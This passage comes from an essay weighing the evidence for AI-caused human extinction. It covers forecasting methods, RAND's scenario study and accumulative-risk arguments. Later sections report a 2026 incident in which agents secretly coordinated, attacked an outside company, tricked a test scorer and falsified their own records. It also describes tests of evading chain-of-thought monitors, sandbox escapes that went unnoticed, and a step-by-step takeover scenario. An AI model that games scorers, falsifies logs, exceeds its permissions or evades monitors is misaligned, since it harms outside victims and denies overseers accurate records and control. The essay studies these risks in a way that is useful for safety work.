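Forecasters can estimate a probability from a group of similar past cases, known as a reference class, as insurers do when they price a policy from the accident records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, but they think extinction through AI is too unlike anything in the past for the method to work. They see no evidence in animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, for example, about whether people can build a superintelligence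 or keep control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often a very large one will strike. Climate models based partly on data from nuclear tests show how much dust it would take to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level intelligence needs by using the brain as a comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far weaker than those about asteroids, and the estimates don't address whether people could control such an AI.

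That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the 2022 tournament participants' explanations and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally killing everyone.

Some of the people who publish such numbers also doubt them. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton recently put the chance of doom at between 10 and 20 per cent, but also told CNN that anyone who gives a probability like that is "really just making a wild guess". Other prominent estimates go as high as 99.99 per cent, the figure given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and people mean different things by "doom".

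Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions does little to show whether a forecaster's estimates of very unlikely events can be trusted. In their thought experiment, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1 per cent, even for events with a chance of one in a million. With the Brier score, a common rule for scoring forecasts, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell them apart reliably. The logarithmic score, another common rule, would need about a hundred million, but it also encourages overestimates. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is safer guessing high.

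The thought experiment applies better to very small probabilities than to larger ones. It shows that a scoring record could not distinguish the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent from one in a million. But about a hundred questions would be enough to expose a forecaster whose 10 per cent predictions came true only 1 per cent of the time. Against an estimate like Ord's one in ten, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other objection, that skill at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to AI. That objection is strong, and the tournament's follow-up supports it, having found no clear connection between accuracy on short-term questions and views about extinction.

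Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials can make sense of these probabilities. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word "optimist" for people whose estimates were about a thousand times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are usually too high, because people who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI will change the world, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These reasons are plausible, but there are also biases in the other direction, such as the superforecasters' failure to foresee AI's recent progress. Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave possible underestimates aside because the burden of proof is on the people who want restrictions. This is a reasonable political principle,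 but it doesn't help us estimate the size of the risk.

Critics are right that the published figures cannot support a precise calculation, but the figures are still decent evidence that many informed people do not consider the danger negligible. They are little help to policymakers who would act very differently at a risk of 0.4 per cent than at 5 per cent.

### What happens without a number

Defenders of forecasting reply that even a government that refuses to estimate the risk has to act on some view of it. Suppose a safety rule would cost society as much as 1,000 deaths would, and would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, the rule is worth having if the risk is above about 1 in 82,000. Ministers who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if they never state a probability. If they did state one, other people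 could at least challenge it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the problem by choosing policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. That works for measures such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, which countries need anyway, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt expensive measures that make sense only if the risk is high. They oppose restrictions on AI development and say these would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. One reader commented on the essay to ask whether uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides.

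Other defenders accept that no past case closely resembles AI but think that several rough comparisons can at least set limits on the probability. Freitas-Groff collected such comparisons in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and concluded that, before considering specific arguments about AI, a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of extinction through superhuman AI by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

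One comparison is with the arrival of a much more intelligent species. A large share of big animals died out soon after humans reached their territory, but most species did not. Freitas-Groff's estimates for this comparison run from zero to 67 per cent, with a weighted mean of 6.7 per cent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5 per cent. The problem of the five experts therefore arises here too.

Another comparison is with earlier inventions that looked threatening. None of them has wiped out humanity, but a short run of good luck doesn't prove that the chance is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical formula that allows for this. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

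0.5 / (n + 1)

The formula gives 6.25 per cent with seven earlier inventions and 0.6 per cent with 81. These figures are close to the two ends of the range that Freitas-Groff reports. The estimate therefore depends on what counts as a threatening invention. Dynamite, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering might all qualify, but there is no agreed list.

A comparison with other suspected causes of extinction, such as asteroids and exploding stars, gives a much lower mean of about 0.005 per cent. The comparison relies partly on the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 estimates, which the foundation itself had called placeholders, so it depends more on expert guesswork than it appears to.

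Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who expects AI to treat people the way people have treated large animals will be far more worried than someone who thinks of it as one more invention.

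Not every available count is useful, though. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from the number of people AI has killed so far would probably give a tiny estimate of extinction risk. That estimate would be based on today's systems, while the fear is about systems that do not exist yet.

Freitas-Groff's highest and lowest starting figures differ by a factor of more than 1,600, which is too wide a range to determine a budget. But they make it harder to start from near certainty of either survival or doom. Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, needs very strong arguments about AI itself to justify that figure, as does anyone who puts the chance at one in a billion.

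### Better questions

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single number. He works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and gives the example of a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One in three is a sensible guess at the odds of rolling a star, since a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you have definite evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and as many as four could have one.

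Lohn calls the one in six "belief", the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the four in six "plausibility", what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them shows how much is unknown. He proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask them to rate separately the strength of the evidence that the catastrophe will happen and the strength of the evidence that it will not.

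The answers could reveal where people disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 per cent and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. Lohn shows that both groups could in principle see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, with a belief of 0.05 per cent. The sceptics would then see substantial evidence against one, while the worried group would see almost none and consider nearly everything about the question unknown. Such groups would need to discuss the reasons for expecting safety, because more argument about how AI might kill people would not bring them together.

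The extra questions would also help in combining experts' answers. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of a catastrophe and another, working from separate evidence, is 20 per cent certain. A standard method of combining their answers gives 32 per cent if both say they know nothing about the rest, but only 4 per cent if both assign the rest to safety. Lohn admits that different methods can produce strange and conflicting results, and that his questions still ask people to quantify what nobody can know. The questions are useful mainly because they make experts say how much of their estimate rests on ignorance.

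Researchers should also test whether question format influences experts as much as it does the public. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen examples of unlikely events expressed as odds. One employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's specialists, most of whom had considered the subject before, but offered no measurement. Until somebody tests this, a median of 5 per cent may partly reflect Grace and colleagues' decision to ask for a percentage.

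Forecasters can get more feedback from questions that can be settled within a few years. The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and specialists gave it 9 per cent. The results will show which group better understands the pace of AI, but they will not directly test anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

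Expert answers could come closer to counting as evidence if the questions were more specific. Researchers could ask whether a certain system can complete a certain step in making a virus, or whether it will copy itself to another computer when given the opportunity, rather than how likely AI is to kill everyone. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about AI risk models, says that few people know enough about both AI and the other relevant field to answer such questions well, and that their time is expensive. Participants wanted to find out whether AI systems could stand in for human experts but worried that nobody had yet shown that this works. For many of these questions, though, researchers don't need a forecast because they can test the system directly.

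## Whether the behaviour of AI systems supports a path to extinction

Tests and incidents show how AI systems behave, but no single test could show that AI might cause human extinction, because extinction would require several things to happen in turn. An AI system, or somebody using one, would have to pursue a goal that involves killing people on a vast scale, have the means to do it, get past everyone who tried to stop it, and leave no survivors.

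As with Carlsmith's six premises, the chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its links, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Suppose, for illustration only, that the chances are 1 in 100 for the aim, 1 in 2 for the means, 1 in 5 for overcoming resistance and 1 in 100 for leaving no survivors. The chance of extinction is then 1 in 100,000. If new evidence raised the chance of the aim to 1 in 2, extinction would become 50 times as likely, but its chance would still be only 1 in 2,000.

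Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns what AI systems aim at and whether people can stop them. The risk of malicious use hardly depends on AI systems' own aims, because some people already want to commit mass murder. A 2025 RAND study examined the means of causing extinction and whether anyone would survive.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND's 2024 assessment said that nobody could specify what an AI would do to cause a global catastrophe. In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to find out. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains their method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and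 too widely scattered. Then they tried to refute it by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

With this design, a single workable scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one among three kinds of threat doesn't show that none exists.

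Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

The team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The study, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*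 (2025), could not establish that this was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out.

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave places near the poles habitable, but industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Vermeer writes that a mass of these gases smaller than the plastic people produce each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The RAND team called this "a true extinction threat" but could not say what AI would contribute to it, so the study's clearest physical route to extinction might not need AI.

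The three threats could also reinforce one another, because people who had survived one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. In every case, though, the team thought that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing until it had succeeded
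- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. The four are useful indicators because observers can check for each without estimating the probability of extinction. They can track how closely governments connect AI to weapons and industrial plants, how well AI systems deceive people in tests, and how much work in power stations and data centres still requires people. Dependence on human workers may be the most informative indicator, because an AI that killed the people who run the electricity grid would soon lose power.

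Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. All would be worthwhile even if AI posed no risk of extinction. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. If an AI gained control of humanity in a similar way, it could then cause extinction by any method and at any pace.

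This objection greatly changes the estimate in the example above. With the chance of a harmful aim at 1 in 2, the chance of the whole chain would rise from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20 if an AI that had overcome all resistance were almost certain to leave no survivors. Much of the disagreement about extinction is therefore about whether the survivors of an AI takeover would still be free to hide, organise and recover.

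The Observatory is right that RAND's scenarios assume an attack on people who can still resist. But the comparison with the Dutch surrender in 1940 assumes that an AI could win a war, and the Dutch surrendered because they expected most of the country to live. When a reader on LessWrong asked for one concrete strategy that RAND had missed, the answers were general, such as ordering part of the population to kill the rest.

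RAND's first requirement is also narrower than the argument about power-seeking, because Bostrom's machines would kill people while pursuing some other goal. Vermeer replies that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. For geoengineering, the study's reason is that the AI would have to conceal its work from human observers. That is true only while those observers can still intervene. An AI already in control would not need to conceal anything, and could make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect.

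### One decisive event or many smaller ones

RAND looked only at deliberate attacks. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the usual picture "decisive", meaning that an abrupt, huge event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In her alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes a long series of smaller disruptions. Each makes society less able to recover from the next, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

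Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Faked images and propaganda are so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals break into networked household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The danger comes from the connections between these problems. A failure in one part of the economy or government spreads to others, which amplify it, and past a certain threshold the whole system changes abruptly. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

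If she is right, the harms that Bender and Gebru want governments to address are early stages of the catastrophe that Bostrom and Ord fear, so report writers don't have to choose between them. Governments would also have to make banks, elections, hospitals and power grids better able to withstand shocks, because keeping control of one superintelligence would not be enough.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis does not require anyone to intend mass harm, but this makes extinction harder to explain, because a collapse could kill billions without anyone trying to kill the survivors. She counts an unrecoverable decline as existential, so her paper gives good reason to list AI under that wide definition but only weakly supports calling it an extinction hazard.

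There is evidence for many of the individual harms, but much less evidence that they add up in the way she describes. Researchers could test this by measuring how long societies take to recover from comparable disruptions, such as cyberattacks on hospitals. If resilience is declining, recovery should slow over the years. A single year of faster recovery would not refute her, because she allows for temporary improvements within a worsening trend.

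### What the 2026 reviews say about losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts this definition, notes, as Ord did, that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. Even a confirmed case would therefore not establish that extinction would follow.

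According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, abilities that could undermine human control improved in tests after January 2025. AI systems became better at working as agents and at automating AI research. Some could tell a test from real use. Some found ways to score well on a test without doing what it was meant to measure, and learned to disguise their plans to do so. But Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether these abilities would grow into a loss of control. Researchers lacked detailed accounts of the threat, and it was hard to say when a system becomes dangerous enough to require action by law.

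*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, likewise states that evidence for such abilities is growing but that the abilities are insufficient for a loss of control. It cites the Safety Report for that judgement, but the report came out in February, so the judgement doesn't take account of what happened in July.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, scored the available tests by how well they measure what they are supposed to measure, and reached a verdict of "weak plausibility" for loss of control. The review attributes this verdict to the immaturity of the tests and explicitly not to a low risk.

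### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days on site and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

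OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

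The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the other agents. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. The agents were trying to mislead the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

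The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They looked only at the period up to 13 July, and their data was missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about 400,000 dollars, and could remove confidential information from their report. They say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The exact counts may be wrong, but the main finding, that hundreds of agents cooperated against their developer's intentions, doesn't depend on them.

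In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, also reported an incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, in a small number of runs of a hacking test, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work.

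These events bear directly on the first link. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, the kind of modest goal Bostrom warned about, and to achieve it they tried to deceive a scorer and attacked an outside company. Unlike Thorstad, whose scruples would stop him from robbing a bank, hundreds of the agents knowingly went beyond what they were allowed to do, so their training had not given them scruples that held under this kind of pressure.

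But the agents in the July incident cheated to pass a test, not to kill anyone. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a summary of a METR report from May, says that AI agents appeared to have no motive to pursue power over the long term, and the July incident does not contradict that. Killing people to reach a goal is far more extreme than breaking a rule to pass a test, and nobody knows whether more capable systems would go that far.

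### What monitors can still see

To overcome human resistance, an AI system would first have to get past the people and programs that supervise it. Developers commonly have one AI system check another by reviewing its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some have weakened faster than they expected.

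A system is harder to supervise if it can solve problems without writing out its reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes AISI's tests of this ability on mathematics problems. Without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often they do this without being told to.

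OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to ordinary progress. Models that are better at predicting text also tend to reason better without writing anything down, and later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI's researchers call these measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers are therefore unlikely to solve the problem just by building better models.

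AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

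The refusals are reassuring about the risk of an AI acting on its own aims, because the model usually declined to do something harmful even when instructed to. The 45 per cent figure is more relevant to the risk that a thief or a hostile government obtains the model and trains it to stop refusing.

Test results, whether reassuring or alarming, have also become harder to interpret. In 96 per cent of runs in one set of pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A system that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or it may break a rule it would otherwise respect because it treats the exercise as a game.

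The companies' assessments are consistent with AISI's. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with records of their activity and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal work. Their reasoning remained readable in these cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in falsifying its reasoning. A company gains little by admitting that its product is harder to supervise, so these admissions deserve some trust. But they describe how well people can monitor a system and don't show how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

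AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to plan. Monitoring is also only the first obstacle an AI would meet. A system that escaped a sandbox unnoticed would still face engineers who could cut its power, and eventually police and armies. The 2026 tests show that monitoring is getting weaker, but they provide almost no evidence about these later obstacles.

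### How far the July incident goes

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" when measured against the cheating known six months earlier. Earlier publicly documented cases typically involved a single agent altering a test or looking up answers. In the July incident, more than 1,000 agents cooperated on projects that outlasted individual agents.

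Cotra also describes how such a group might later take power. Some agents would keep running in secret inside an AI company and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. They would draw in newer, more capable models as the company built them. The company would meanwhile hand more of its work to AI, until the group controlled the development of future systems. If governments and armed forces depended on those systems by then, the group could seize power. Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step, a lasting secret presence, by about the end of February 2027.

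Her comparison is a personal judgement about how far agents have moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceit. No one can check the figure of 50 per cent against any scale, and it covers takeover, not extinction. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what the mechanism would be, listing possibilities from robots to biological weapons, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Cristianini had asked for much the same explanation three years earlier. Cotra's sequence explains much of the mechanism for the stages inside a company, and the agents' behaviour in July makes those stages more believable. It is vague about how the group would seize armies.

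Another reader wondered whether "rogue agency" was the wrong description, since the agents may simply have been trying very hard to finish their tasks and found it useful to communicate and hide information. That explanation may well be correct, but it does little to reduce the concern, because Bostrom's argument depends only on agents behaving in this way.

The setting is a better reason to think such incidents are weak evidence that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, many of their tasks were impossible, and everything they attacked was a computer. An agent that cheats under those conditions might behave well when ordering supplies for a hospital. The incident also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that unreliable systems will fail early, before anyone trusts them with important jobs. But it happened inside an AI company, where their expectation of slow adoption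 is least convincing, and the attack reached an outside business before the agents stopped. Many of them stopped abruptly on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why, so the end of the attack is poor evidence that people were in control.

After 2026, it is no longer reasonable to treat misalignment as conjecture. AI systems have knowingly acted against their developers' intentions, in large numbers and with real victims. It is still reasonable to doubt that this leads to extinction, because nobody has seen an AI system control a major weapon or industrial plant against people's wishes, or keep itself running without human workers. Those steps are supported only by arguments such as RAND's and the Observatory's.

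### What would change the assessment

Some future observations would give one side or the other good reason to think again:

| Link | Would make extinction through AI more plausible | Would make it less plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Agents go on gathering resources or influence after their task has ended | Developers trace the July behaviour to a fault in training, and it stays away once they correct it |
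| Means | AI runs a complicated physical operation, such as a chemical plant, with hardly any human help | AI keeps failing at physical work while it improves at software |
| Resistance | A secret group of agents survives a company's efforts to remove it | Monitors reliably catch agents that know about them and try to evade them |
| No survivors | Robots maintain power stations and chip factories by themselves | Detailed studies find that isolated communities would outlast every threat AI could create |

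METR has asked for investigations that would supply some of the evidence about aims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether the developer's planned corrections would remove the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question is the most relevant to extinction. If agents that cheated freely still refused to endanger anyone's life, the July incident would look like a failure to follow rules rather than the start of something deadlier. Researchers could test this in simulation, although a model might behave differently if it detected signs of a test.

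Cotra's forecast offers an early check on resistance. If a company discovers a lasting secret group of agents by the end of February 2027, her account will deserve much more weight. If no company does, that will be weaker evidence for the sceptics, because she predicted only that agents would be capable of forming such a group, and because a successful one would be hard to detect, especially if monitoring weakens.

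Only a catastrophe could fully test the last link. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that extinction from any cause would take events that have been very rare in history or have never happened. Researchers can still narrow the question by studying how long remote communities could live without trade, or how soon an AI's data centres would fail without staff. These studies would not require a superintelligence, and their results would also apply to nuclear war and pandemics.
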